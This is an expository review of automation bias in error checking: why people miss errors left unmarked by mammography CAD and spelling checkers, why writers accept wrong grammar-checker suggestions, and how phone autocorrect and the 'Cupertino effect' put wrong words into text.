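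Studies of other tasks have found that people using automation can miss problems both when they check less and when they check enough. Gadala describes a study by Metzger in which air traffic controllers who missed a conflict between aircraft had looked at the radar display less often with automation than without it. In another study, by Ho and colleagues (2005), older adults missed many of an automated aid's failures even though they monitored it sufficiently.

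### Computer-aided mammography

Screening for breast cancer with detection software closely resembles proofreading with a spelling checker. A specialist called a film reader examines X-rays of a woman's breasts and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas that might be cancer, but it leaves some cancers unmarked, just as a spelling checker leaves some errors unmarked.

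In a British trial, 50 film readers examined 180 mammography cases, 60 of them cancers, with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). On average, CAD neither helped nor harmed their performance, but it had missed too few of the cancers for the trial to show what happens when it fails. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled a harder set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Half were cancers, and CAD had failed on 20 of those 30, leaving nine unmarked and marking 11 only in the wrong place. Twenty film readers from the original trial examined the set with CAD and did surprisingly badly. The researchers then gave the same cases to 19 other film readers without CAD, to find out whether the cases were too hard.

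The table gives the share of decisions in each group that were correct, meaning that the film reader recalled a woman who had cancer.

| Cancers | Number | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All | 30 | 52% | 68% |

Both explanations for the poor results were partly right. A review that drew on experienced film readers' ratings found that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. But even with those six excluded, people using CAD recalled only 33% of the cancers it had left unmarked, while people working without it recalled 54%.

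The comparison is seriously weakened because Alberdi and colleagues thought of the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign people to the two groups at random. The group with CAD recalled fewer cancers of every kind, including the correctly marked ones, and wrongly recalled slightly fewer healthy women. Some of these differences could be chance, but together they are what one would expect if that group was more reluctant to recall anyone. The gap was much larger for unmarked cancers, which suggests that CAD played a part, although general reluctance would also show up most clearly in borderline cases.

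The original trial avoids this problem because every reader saw every case both with and without CAD. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed its data and found that CAD had no effect on average but had opposite effects on different readers. With CAD, the 44 less accurate film readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six most accurate recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 hardest.

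This closely resembles the Pittsburgh result, in that the most skilled were harmed, but it rests on few observations. Six people judging 15 cancers each made about 90 decisions, so the loss amounts to roughly 13 of them. The researchers also chose where to divide the groups after looking at the data, and described the analysis as exploratory. The best performers were chosen by their unaided scores, so some of them will have been lucky and will do worse the next time with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues doubted that this mattered much, because overall accuracy was only weakly related to the share of cancers that a film reader recalled.

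Other groups have reported similar harm from missing marks. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes a study by Taplin and colleagues (2006) in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice. When they used computer-aided detection software, the radiologists detected more of the visible cancers that it marked and fewer of those it left unmarked.

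Mammography also provides better evidence of resolved doubt than any study of text editing. In observations the chapter reports, Hartswood and colleagues saw film readers use the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall someone, although the software's makers had explicitly warned against this. Alberdi and colleagues analyzed 5,839 written reports from the original trial to see which spots on the films people had considered. Film readers found many spots they had considered without CAD more suspicious when CAD marked them, so the marks changed how people judged spots they could already see. When CAD had not marked a cancer, film readers using it were less likely to detect the spot or to consider it malignant, which fits either explanation.

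A third possible mechanism is that a film reader who knows the computer's marks are coming may demand stronger evidence before recalling someone, and so let a borderline case go before seeing the marks. Gadala found evidence of such a shift in a glaucoma experiment, in which eye specialists changed their treatment decisions when they knew they would receive computer advice. A writer who plans to run the checker at the end might likewise leave a doubtful word for it to catch.

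The parallel with CAD is weaker for reduced search. Film readers in the British trial were told to examine the films before looking at the computer's marks, so a missing mark should not have affected where they looked. In a word processor, the marks are usually on the page from the start and can guide the writer's eyes. CAD also produces many false alarms, with an average of about two marks per case in one evaluation, so an image with no marks is unusual and seems meaningful, whereas nearly every word in a text is unmarked.

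### Rare errors and visual search

If a checker catches most errors, the ones it misses are rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching for a target on a screen miss it far more often when it seldom appears. Later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and it has proved hard to reduce. A writer could therefore proofread less well with a checker on, even without trusting it at all, because there are fewer errors left to find.

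Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. Some think searchers give up sooner when targets are rare. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) instead argues that, at least in moving displays, an item has to stand out more before people examine it. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) mainly blame drifting attention, based on a study of 60 people that compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials. Any of these could happen to a writer proofreading a page with few errors.

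Feedback may be the most important limit on the comparison with proofreading, though. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 80% or 20% of trials. When 106 participants were told after each trial whether they had been right, they missed more of the rare targets and gave up sooner when there was nothing to find. Another 98 participants received no feedback, and rarity had no reliable effect on how many targets they missed, but they reported more targets that weren't there. Writers are more like the second group, since they get no feedback when they read past an error.

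Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses happened because people responded too quickly, and that they caught their mistakes when they could correct their last response. Writers can also go back and reread a sentence at any time, although nothing prompts them to.

*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes a task that may be closer to editing. People looked for two types of target and missed more of whichever was rarer, even when the total number of targets stayed the same, so a general decline in vigilance could not explain the difference. A writer who spends most of an editing session dealing with underlined words might similarly get worse at spotting errors without an underline.

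Rarity is unlikely to explain much of the Pittsburgh result. The checker marked five of the ten errors among the test items, so the errors left for the students to find were half as common, whereas targets in the laboratory experiments became four or five times rarer. Researchers could test this by correcting the five marked errors in advance and giving the letter to writers with the checker off. If these writers found as many of the remaining errors as unaided writers find in the original letter, rarity would not be the cause.

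## Why writers accept wrong corrections

A checker's wrong correction gets into a text only if the writer accepts it, whereas a missed error can stay there unnoticed. In the Pittsburgh letter, both high and low scorers changed correct passages because Word had marked them. But the evidence on whether people follow a checker's suggestions is mixed. Lavolette, Polio and Kahng (2015), in *The accuracy of computer-assisted feedback and students’ responses to it*, found that students writing in a second language made changes in response to 56% of a checker's false alarms but ignored more than a quarter of its marks on real errors. In laboratory experiments, people have even made too little use of a highly reliable aid.

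### False alarms and wrong replacements

Checkers sometimes flag text that is already correct. Lavolette and colleagues tested Criterion, an Educational Testing Service program that comments on students' essays. It marked the complete sentence "This shouldn't stop us from looking for guidelines along the way" as a fragment. Names also cause false alarms. In *Automated Editing of EFL Student Writing*, Venema (2023) ran debate speeches by Japanese university students through Microsoft Word, which suggested changing the surname Yamawaki to Yamasaki. Word marked names 20 times, and only two of those marks led to a corrected error.

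In other cases the checker finds a real error but suggests the wrong replacement. A college textbook page, Macmillan's *Make spell checkers work for you*, describes a student who typed "fantic" for "frantic" and got "fanatic" as the first suggestion. Both words are one letter away from "fantic", so the checker cannot use edit distance to choose between them. Accepting "fanatic" turns a non-word error into a real-word error, so the underline disappears even though the word is still wrong.

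Grammar checkers can also misdiagnose an error. One student in the Criterion experiment wrote "he lead the army to win the war", meaning "led". Criterion does not appear to check for tense errors, and it labeled this a subject-verb agreement error. A student who trusted the label would write "he leads", which fixes the agreement but puts a past event in the present tense.

A wrong correction can still be good English. Google Docs suggested that a student change "is high level in the world" to "is the highest in the world". Venema took the student to mean "one of the highest levels in the world", so the correction overstated the student's claim.

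To reject a false alarm, a writer has to be confident that the original was right. This is easy with a familiar surname but much harder with an article or preposition in a foreign language. When the writer already knows that a word needs fixing but the checker suggests the wrong replacement, the writer has to notice that it is not the intended word. Someone who typed "fantic" in a hurry probably knows the difference between "frantic" and "fanatic", and would only have to read the suggestion before clicking on it.

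### Measuring the willingness to accept advice

A writer who accepts many wrong corrections may be bad at telling good advice from bad, or may be inclined to accept any advice. *Automated Assistance and Perceptions of Trust and Confidence* used signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates these two explanations. The thesis reports five experiments in which people judged which of two similar sentences was better or whether a single sentence was correct. A fictional writing aid made suggestions and estimated how likely each was to be right. Because the aid was fictional, its reliability could differ between groups of participants.

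In the usual form of the theory, *H* is the share of right suggestions that a person accepts, and *F* is the share of wrong suggestions that the person accepts. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. Two formulas then describe the person's behavior:

discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

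If *d′* is zero, the person accepts right and wrong suggestions equally often. A negative *c* means the person leans toward accepting suggestions, and a positive *c* means the person leans toward rejecting them.

In this invented example, three writers each receive 100 suggestions, 50 right and 50 wrong. The last column shows how many good decisions they would make if 90 of the suggestions were right.

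| Writer | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | *d′* | *c* | Good decisions, 50 right | Good decisions, 90 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 45 | 25 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 70 | 86 |
| Neutral | 37 | 13 | 1.3 | 0 | 74 | 74 |
| Skeptical | 25 | 5 | 1.3 | +0.6 | 70 | 54 |

All three writers are equally good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. The trusting writer accepts five times as many wrong corrections as the skeptical writer only because the trusting writer is more willing to accept any suggestion. Counting only the wrong corrections accepted would make the skeptical writer look best, even though that writer also rejects half of the right suggestions.

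The best amount of bias depends on how often the advice is right. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology article, gives the standard formula for a case in which both kinds of mistake cost the same. If *p* is the share of suggestions that are right, the ideal bias is:

*c** = ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] ÷ *d′*

When half of the suggestions are right, the ideal bias is zero, and the neutral writer does best. When 90% are right, the ideal bias is about −1.7, a much stronger leaning toward acceptance than even the trusting writer has. A person with that bias would make about 91 good decisions out of 100, compared with 90 for someone who accepted every suggestion without reading it.

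When a checker is right nine times out of ten, reading its suggestions carefully adds surprisingly little to the number of good decisions, at least for a person whose judgment is no better than in this example. Careful reading can still matter a great deal if some mistakes do more harm than others. An altered name in a contract can do far more damage than a leftover comma error. If accepting a wrong correction did nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the ideal bias in the example would go back to zero.

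### Sensing reliability, and underusing it

Participants in *Automated Assistance and Perceptions of Trust and Confidence* could tell how well the aid was doing without being told. Those with a more reliable aid were more willing to accept its advice. They also performed better, trusted the aid more and felt more confident in their own answers. Their general trust in similar systems and their belief in their own ability made less difference than previous research had suggested, although belief in their own ability may matter more when the advice is weak.

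These results are hard to reconcile with blind trust, since a person who followed any advice would accept as much from a bad aid as from a good one. People can probably judge an aid by how often it agrees with them. Suppose a writer makes 100 choices between two sentences and would get 80 right alone. If the aid is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the writer's, the two will agree on about 74 choices. With an aid that is right only 60% of the time, they will agree on about 56. The writer can notice that difference without knowing any of the correct answers for certain.

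However, writers who know how reliable a checker is overall cannot tell from that which of its suggestions are wrong. A writer can correctly believe that a checker is right nine times out of ten and still accept the one suggestion in ten that is wrong.

The participants also underused the most reliable aid, rejecting advice they would have done better to accept. They tended to think they were better than other people at the task. They overestimated their chances of being right during the task, but were less overconfident afterwards, when they estimated how many answers they had got right.

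Overconfidence could explain why people sense how reliable an aid is but still underuse it. Suppose the writer with 80 right answers believes the true figure is 95. After agreeing with the better aid on 74 choices, the writer would estimate that it is right about 77% of the time instead of 90%. After agreeing with the worse aid on 56, the writer would estimate about 57%. The writer ranks the two aids correctly but badly underrates the better one, so keeping their own answer will seem sensible in any disagreement. That gives 80 right answers, while following the better aid would have given 90. This illustration does not establish that overconfidence caused the underuse in the experiments.

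The experiments differ from ordinary editing in two ways that could affect the results. The participants judged sentences that someone else had written, so they had no intended meaning of their own to preserve. They also had to answer every time, whereas a writer at a word processor can ignore an underline and keep typing.

### How often grammar checkers are right

Whether writers accept too much advice or too little depends on how good the advice is. Lavolette and colleagues examined 1,540 marks that Criterion made on student essays. Of these, 75% identified the error correctly, 14% pointed to a real error but mislabeled it, and 11% were false alarms.

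The dissertation *Automated writing evaluation for formative second language assessment* tested Grammarly, a popular commercial checker, on 53 essay drafts by undergraduates in a second-language writing course. Grammarly's marks were correct 92% of the time and its corrections 91% of the time, but it found only 51% of the errors that human readers found.

Venema compared the 2021 versions of the Word and Google Docs checkers on about 12,000 words of student writing. Google Docs made 248 marks, compared with Word's 130, and more of its suggestions solved the problem.

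| Checker | Advice that was right | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 75% of marks, or 89% including mislabeled errors | 46% of the faulty clause groups |
| Grammarly | 92% of marks, 91% of corrections | 49% of errors |
| Word | 71% of suggestions | not measured |
| Google Docs | 82% of suggestions | not measured |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Venema counted a suggestion as successful only if it left the whole clause or sentence correct, reasoning that a partial correction can give a writer false confidence in the rest. Changing "the all success countries" to "all success countries" removed one error but counted as a failure because the phrase was still wrong. The Criterion figure for missed errors is somewhat lenient because Lavolette and colleagues counted a main clause and its dependent clauses as found if Criterion marked any error there.

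A checker's accuracy also varies widely between kinds of error, which an average doesn't show. Criterion's marks for capitalization were right 97% of the time, but 38% of its marks for an unnecessary article ("a", "an" or "the") and 25% of its marks for prepositions were on correct text. A student who learns to trust the program on capital letters may therefore trust it too much on articles.

Better checkers mark harder errors. Of Word's 130 marks, 104 were for spacing, names, capitalization or punctuation, while Google Docs most often marked articles, word choice, singular and plural forms, and prepositions. In *Automated written corrective feedback*, Ranalli found that Grammarly marked ten times as many common second-language error types as Microsoft's checker in the same student texts. Second-language writers most need help with these harder errors, but they are also least able to tell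 whether that help is right. A missing space is easy to see, but whether "save the money" should be "save money" depends on what the writer means and on conventions that even advanced learners find difficult.

Checkers can improve quickly, so these figures apply to particular versions. In an informal test that Venema mentions, Google Docs found two of seven planted errors in 2019 and five in 2021.

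### Second-language students and fallible feedback

Lavolette and colleagues give the most detailed count of how writers respond to good and bad marks. Their 32 participants were students in academic writing classes at an American university, most of them Chinese speakers. In a 70-minute training session, the researchers told the students that Criterion was not always accurate and showed them examples of correct marks, wrong labels and false alarms. The students then had 40 minutes to write each essay and 20 minutes to revise it using Criterion's marks.

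| What Criterion had marked | Number of marks | Followed by a related change |
|---|---|---|
| A real error, correctly labeled | 808 | 587 (73%) |
| A real error, wrongly labeled | 138 | 100 (72%) |
| Correct text | 112 | 63 (56%) |

The students were somewhat more likely to respond to a mark when it was right. If we treat the first and last rows as right and wrong advice, *d′* is about 0.4 and *c* is about −0.4, which means the students leaned toward acceptance and were only slightly able to tell a good mark from a false alarm. Lavolette and colleagues suggest that students changed correct text because they were not always sure it was right.

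The students still changed faulty text far more often than correct text (687 changes versus 63), because most of the marks pointed to real errors. According to the formula for ideal bias, people this poor at telling good marks from false alarms should act on nearly all of them. The students would have done better to act on more marks, provided their changes usually fixed the error.

That condition is uncertain, because Lavolette and colleagues counted any change related to the mark without judging whether it was an improvement. The students therefore spoiled at most 63 correct passages and repaired at most 687 faulty ones. In another study of Criterion, Hoang (2021) found that students corrected 56.2% of the errors it flagged. Lavolette and colleagues also cite a 2011 study of article errors, in which students fixed 37% by following Criterion's advice, tried and failed to fix 12%, removed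 20% by changing the content, and ignored 31%. Even at these lower rates, acting on a mark would usually do more good than harm, because most failed attempts leave an error where there already was one.

The experiment also had no group that revised without marks. Students rereading their essays might have changed a few of the 63 correct passages anyway, so not every change counts as automation bias.

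Students may have made some changes to raise their scores, even when they doubted the marks. Criterion scored the essay after each submission, and the researchers included this feature because they thought students who wanted a higher score might respond to more marks.

Individual students responded to between 16% and 96% of the correct marks. These rates rose over the semester, from 66% on the first essay to 85% on the last among students who got their marks straight after writing, and from 69% to 79% among those who waited one to three weeks. Criterion did not become significantly more accurate over the same period. Lavolette and colleagues conclude that the students got better at responding, but that result covers only correct marks. If responses to false alarms rose by the same amount, the students had become more willing to follow marks in general but no better at judging which were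 correct.

The students also didn't respond most to the most reliable kinds of marks. They acted on 87% of the marks for subject-verb agreement, but only 59% of the marks for capitalization, which were almost never wrong. They acted on 47% of the marks for spelling, which were often wrong, partly because Criterion treated plurals such as "advices" as misspellings. Perhaps the students recognized that the spelling marks were unreliable, as the participants in the laboratory experiments recognized a poor aid. But that can't explain why they left so many capitalization errors uncorrected.

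Effort may have been a factor, since Criterion usually shows where an error is and leaves the student to work out the correction. Liu and Yu (2022), in *L2 learners’ engagement with automated feedback*, tracked the eye movements of 24 Chinese learners of English as they revised their writing with a program that gave advice at three levels of explicitness. The learners acted on less of the indirect advice, and did so less successfully. A ready-made correction is easier to use, even when it is wrong. Liu and Yu warn that faulty feedback may lead learners to make inaccurate changes, and they advise teachers to help students check it.

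Grammarly usually offers ready-made corrections. Ranalli (2021), in *L2 student engagement with automated feedback on writing*, recorded the screens of six Mandarin-speaking university students as they used it on essays for their courses, and interviewed them about their decisions. The students treated the suggestions as proofreading and not as a chance to learn, perhaps because accepting a specific correction takes so little work. Earlier studies had attributed more successful use of automated feedback to better English, but Ranalli found that it depended on how much the students trusted Grammarly.

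In *Student engagement with automated written corrective feedback (AWCF) provided by Grammarly*, Koltovskaia (2020) followed two college students in the same way. One relied too heavily on Grammarly and accepted its suggestions blindly. The other questioned the suggestions but did little to check them. Both made a moderate number of changes to their drafts. Doubting a suggestion does not help much if the writer never checks it, because they still have to guess whether to accept it. At the 91% accuracy the dissertation measured, a student who accepts every correction will be wrong about once in every eleven, and one who rejects corrections at random will leave many more errors than that.

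Hoang found that students mostly processed Criterion's feedback superficially, but engaged with it more when it was unhelpful. Students are therefore most likely to accept wrong corrections that are plausible. A student who reads the suggestion "fanatic" in a sentence about someone frantic will probably stop, but "is the highest in the world" reads well, and only someone thinking about what the sentence claims would object.

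Many marks get no response. Venema encouraged his students to use the checker in Google Docs, but they submitted homework that still contained many marked errors. He was not studying their decisions, and some students may have considered a mark and rejected it. But 82% of the suggestions solved the problem, so these students lost more by ignoring good advice than they could have by accepting bad advice.

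### Wrong words in student essays

The textbook that describes "fantic" draws on surveys of college essays that Andrea Lunsford, an American scholar of writing, conducted with her colleagues. Macmillan reported that spelling checkers had eliminated many once-common misspellings over two decades, and that wrong words had become the most common surface error in college writing. According to the textbook, spelling checkers are partly to blame because students accept suggestions without looking at them.

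This is plausible, and the "fantic" case shows how it can happen. But a survey of finished essays counts errors without recording how they got there. A student who wrote "fanatic" for "frantic" may have accepted a suggestion or had the word changed by autocorrect, but may also have mistyped it or confused the two words. The checker introduced the error if the student accepted its suggestion, but only failed to catch it if the student typed "fanatic" directly.

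Wrong words can also become the most common error without becoming more frequent. In another invented example, a set of essays contains 300 misspellings and 120 wrong words, and checkers remove 260 of the misspellings. The 120 wrong words are now three times as common as the 40 remaining misspellings, although the checkers added no wrong words. To show that checkers had caused an increase, researchers would have to compare the number of wrong words per thousand words in similar essays written with and without a checker.

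Even then, the comparison would combine several causes. A record of the writing process would be more useful, since it would show what the student typed, what the checker suggested and what the student clicked. Researchers could then compare the number of wrong words that came from accepted suggestions with the number of misspellings those suggestions corrected. Without these records, the surveys are good evidence of which errors remain in student writing, but only weak evidence of how often writers accept bad advice.

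### Tools that rewrite the sentence

Older checkers mostly propose changing a word or two, but newer ones can rewrite a whole sentence. *Grammarly* (Sanic, 2025) describes how the product grew from a basic spelling checker into an assistant that comments on clarity, engagement and tone as well as correctness, and now includes generative AI. A writer given a rewritten sentence has to decide whether it is better than the original and still means the same thing.

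A checker's rewrite of a sentence usually contains several changes, and the writer may be able to accept them all with one click. If each change has a 98% chance of being harmless, a rewrite with ten independent changes has about an 82% chance of containing no harmful ones. A writer who checks most of the changes and finds them sensible may accept the whole sentence, including a change that alters its meaning.

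Venema's figures suggest that larger corrections are riskier, although the software was from 2021. Google Docs made 31 suggestions that dealt with more than one type of problem, and 21 of them (68%) left the text correct. The figure for all its suggestions was 82%, which implies about 84% for the simpler ones. The larger corrections probably involved worse sentences, which would be harder for anyone to repair. In one that worked, Google Docs changed "increasing the wage rate lead increasing" to "increasing the wage rate leads to increasing", which fixed the verb and supplied the missing preposition.

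Writers seem to be less guarded about language than about content. AlphaGalileo's press release *New Study Reveals Why Students Reject ChatGPT Feedback in Academic Writing* reports that students accepted ChatGPT's feedback on grammar and vocabulary more readily than its feedback on arguments and evidence. That makes sense when a correction affects only the language, since a student knows more about the argument than about English prepositions. But a rewritten sentence can also change the content. Changing "high level" to "the highest" looks like a grammar correction but alters a factual claim, so a student who accepts grammar advice without much thought may accept it too.

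Advice on style can also make a text worse without introducing any errors. Ernst (2025), in *The Effects of Automated Writing Evaluation Technology on Improving Student Writing*, asked four college writing instructors to compare 85 pairs of essays. One essay in each pair had been revised with EasyBib Plus, which flags vague wording, unclear transitions and weak arguments as well as grammatical errors. The instructors preferred the revised version significantly less often than about half the time, the rate expected if the program made no difference.

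Ernst did the study before ChatGPT appeared, so it provides little evidence of what current language models can do. The instructors also judged the essays as a whole, and a version with fewer grammatical errors could still be less persuasive than the other. Still, the result suggests that the number of suggestions a writer accepts is a poor measure of how much the text has improved.

Unlike anyone else who checks a rewritten sentence, the writer knows what it was meant to say. Venema had to guess the student's intention before he could call "the highest in the world" a mistake, but the student would have known at once if they understood the difference between the two phrases. Writers still have to compare the new sentence with what they meant or with the original wording, because a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning doesn't look wrong when read alone.

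## Autocorrect changes that writers leave in place

Unlike a checker, which leaves the typed word in place unless the writer chooses to change it, autocorrect replaces the word automatically. The replacement stays in the text unless the writer notices and undoes it.

Autocorrect saves a lot of effort when it is right, as it usually is. When it is wrong, the error can reach the final text without anyone looking at it. Nobody knows how often that happens, because an unnoticed replacement looks like any other word. The best counts of unnoticed changes come from spreadsheets, where the software turns some gene names into dates.

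### How a phone keyboard chooses a word

*Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (Ouyang, Rybach and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google's phone keyboard handles typing slips, and cites an error rate of 8% to 9% per letter. If slips occurred independently, more than a third of five-letter words would contain at least one.

The keyboard records the exact position of each tap as well as the key it landed on. It then calculates how likely that position would be if the writer had been aiming at each of the nearby keys. The calculation uses a bell curve centered on each key, so a tap on the R key near its border with T is also fair evidence for T. The program also allows for skipped letters ("farenheit") and extra ones ("truely").

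A language model scores how well each possible word fits the preceding words. The keyboard combines this score with the evidence from the taps, much as the noisy channel model combined two probabilities to correct "acress". It then compares the best candidate with the letters the writer actually tapped, which engineers call the literal. If the candidate beats the literal by a set margin, the keyboard replaces the word as soon as the writer types a space or punctuation mark. Candidates that fall short can still appear as suggestions above the keys.

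Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a keyboard that changes "you're far" to "you're fat". R and T are neighbors, and the language model may rate "fat" as more likely after "you're". The position of the tap matters as well. If *d* is the distance from the tap to the center of a key and *s* is the typical scatter of taps, the odds that the writer was aiming at R and not T are:

odds from the tap = exp[(*d*² for T − *d*² for R) ÷ 2*s*²]

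The figures below are invented. They are based on taps that scatter by 0.4 of a key's width and a language model that rates "fat" 10 times as likely as "far". The writer means "far" and hits the R key every time.

| Where the tap lands | Odds for R from the tap | Combined odds for "fat" | Margin of 3 to 1 | Margin of 12 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center of R | 22.8 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 | "far" stays | "far" stays |
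| 0.2 of a key toward T | 6.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | "far" stays | "far" stays |
| 0.4 of a key toward T | 1.9 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 | becomes "fat" | "far" stays |

The writer typed the same three letters each time, but the keyboard changed one of them when the margin was lower. Google's keyboard makes such changes less likely by adding a penalty for replacing a valid word, which has the same effect as the higher margin in the table. But with the penalty, a writer who meant "fat" and just missed the T would be left with "far".

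Autocorrect's margin for replacing a word serves the same purpose as a checker's threshold for marking one. A writer can ignore the underline when a checker wrongly marks "far", but a wrong replacement by autocorrect puts a new error in the text. Designers therefore have good reason to require more confidence before replacing a word than before marking it.

The language model may not include names and slang, so the keyboard needs to treat them separately. It scores an unfamiliar string by how plausible its letter sequence is, so that it doesn't automatically turn every new name into a common word. It can also learn words from the writer's past typing or contact list.

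Some keyboards also revise earlier words. If a writer types "Food" and then "luck", the keyboard may change "Food" to "Good", which is probably what the writer meant. Ouyang and colleagues call this post-correction. They warn that it may surprise people and that mistaken post-corrections take time to fix, so they suggest limiting it to very recent words and replacements that are very likely to be right.

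### Why the change is easy to miss

Autocorrect changes are easy to miss because they happen as the writer starts the next word and may be looking at the keys. According to *Proofread* (2024), which describes another feature of Google's keyboard, fast typists like to watch only the keyboard and not check the words they have entered. That feature lets them put off checking and then correct the whole text with one tap.

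Using word suggestions takes more attention than autocorrect. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026) presents a computer model of a person typing, in which using a suggestion takes two extra actions, looking at the list and picking a word from it. Autocorrect requires neither, so it is quick, but a writer can miss its changes.

A word that autocorrect inserts looks like the rest of the text unless the software highlights its changes. The word is normally in the dictionary, so a spelling checker that relies on lookup won't mark it. Autocorrect can turn a harmless non-word error into a real-word error, or create a real-word error where there was no error. People also miss some of these errors, as Burgoyne's students did.

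Experience only partly protects writers from unwanted changes. They can learn that the keyboard always changes a certain surname, but they can't predict when it will change "far" because a finger landed slightly to the right. Writers who never see their original misspelling also can't learn from it, which may affect their spelling.

In Skitka's terms, leaving a wrong autocorrection in place is closer to an omission error than to a commission error, although the software caused the problem that the writer overlooked.

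### From cooperation to Cupertino

Long before smartphones, office software was putting "Cupertino", the name of the Californian city where Apple has its headquarters, into European documents in place of "cooperation". Ben Zimmer, then an editor at Oxford University Press, explained why in *When Spellcheckers Attack*, which the press published in 2007. Some older spelling checkers had "co-operation" in their word lists but not "cooperation", so they marked the unhyphenated form as an error and gave "Cupertino" as their first suggestion.

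Translators at the European Union noticed the problem and called it the Cupertino effect. Word Spy's *Cupertino effect* quotes the earliest known use of the term, from an article Elizabeth Muller wrote for a translators' magazine in September 2000. She reported that most of her colleagues knew about the effect and had added "cooperation" to their checkers' dictionaries. Zimmer brought the term to a wider audience in 2006 through the linguistics blog Language Log, as he recalls in the blog's *Cupertinos in the spotlight* (2013).

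*ECB Press conference* (Duisenberg, 1998), a transcript on the European Central Bank's website, still contains one example. A journalist asks about a German proposal for closer coordination between monetary and fiscal policy, and "where the limits of this Cupertino would be". The same transcript also contains "co-operation agreements", with a hyphen. This fits Zimmer's explanation, because the old word lists accepted the hyphenated form and rejected the unhyphenated one.

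Zimmer also quotes a German NATO officer as saying that "the Cupertino with our Italian comrades proved to be very fruitful". The blog Revealing Errors identifies the source as "Atlas raises the world", an article that NATO's Stabilisation Force published on May 14, 2003. By then the translators' magazine had been warning about the error for more than two years.

It is less clear whether these are examples of autocorrect. In Zimmer's 2007 account, the software only marked the word and suggested a replacement, so a person must have accepted it. But Michael Quinion, a British writer on language, reports in World Wide Words' *Cupertino* that when he tried Word 97 set to British English, it changed "cooperation" to "Cupertino" automatically. In a 2011 column quoted in *the cupertino effect and other tech neologisms*, Zimmer himself described the software as replacing the word. The published documents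 would look the same either way, so they show that a wildly wrong word can get past everyone who handles a text, but not whether a person accepted the change or the software made it automatically.

In March 2009, the Republican committee of the District of Columbia put out a press release attacking "Vive Kendra", an Obama administration official whose real name was Vivek Kundra. In Language Log's *Cupertino Creep hits DC GOP* (2009), Zimmer points out that "Vive" and "Kendra" were Microsoft Word's first suggestions for the two names.

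Thierry Fontenelle, a Microsoft employee, replied that Word would not have made this change by itself. Word had an option to apply the checker's suggestions automatically, but it applied only high-confidence ones, such as "information" for "infromation". When a reader turned the option on and typed Kundra's name, Word underlined it but did not replace it. Someone must therefore have chosen the wrong names, possibly by accident. The reader could easily imagine clicking "Change All", which replaces every instance of a word, when he meant "Ignore".

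The press release is therefore an example of a wrong correction that a writer accepted, although people often tell such stories as jokes about autocorrect. These stories are a biased sample because people pass on the funny replacements, and nobody collects the messages in which autocorrect changed "were" to "we're", even if such changes are far more common. Some readers also suspect that many of the phone conversations on humor websites are made up.

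### What typing studies have measured

To judge how much harm autocorrect does, researchers would need to know how often it changes a word wrongly, how often writers catch the mistake, and how long they take to fix it. Most published figures measure something slightly different.

Ouyang and colleagues tested their keyboard on more than 3,000 words that people had tapped out from set sentences. The participants typed quickly and did not fix their mistakes, so any corrections came from the software.

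| Keyboard | Wrong words when tapping |
|---|---|
| Google's earlier system | 6.31% |
| New system | 5.78% |
| New system with post-correction | 5.07% |

In one sentence, post-correction changed "a while lot" to "a whole lot" once the next word was available. The error rates are low considering how many slips people make on a phone, so the software probably repairs most of them. But the rates include both slips that the keyboard failed to repair and correct words that it changed to wrong ones, so a keyboard could get 5% of words wrong without making any wrong replacements.

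Autocorrections are a small part of typing. *Effects of Personality Type on Trust in Autocorrect and Preferences* (Kneifel, Spaeth and Stuerzlinger, 2022) cites a 2018 study by Buschek and colleagues that recorded people's everyday typing on their phones and found that autocorrections made up 0.6% of all events. If most of those events were key presses, that is roughly one autocorrection every 30 words. The figure includes both correct and incorrect changes.

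Kneifel and colleagues watched 22 people, aged 15 to 66, write on their own phones. Eighteen had autocorrect on, and seven of those said they did not trust it. When asked informally why they kept it on, participants gave the impression that they cared little about typing efficiency, did not know autocorrect was optional, or could not find the setting. Some typed with what the researchers call "reckless abandon", relying on the software to correct their mistakes.

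The participants corrected every error, but the researchers thought this might be because an experimenter was present and the study took place in an office. They suggested that in everyday messages, people may knowingly leave a wrong word if the reader can guess the intended one from context or if the mistake is funny.

The same paper cites a study by Palin and colleagues of 37,370 volunteers, and reports that the volunteers left 2.3% of errors uncorrected. Typing researchers usually express uncorrected errors as a share of the characters in the final text, and if the 2.3% was calculated that way, it is not evidence that people caught almost all their mistakes. The figure also covers all typing errors, not just the ones that autocorrect introduced.

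*Neural Search Space in Gboard Decoder* (2024) reports live tests of a new version of Google's keyboard on millions of users. The main measure was the share of words that people changed after entering them, which the engineers treat as an approximate error rate. The new version lowered this share and raised typing speed.

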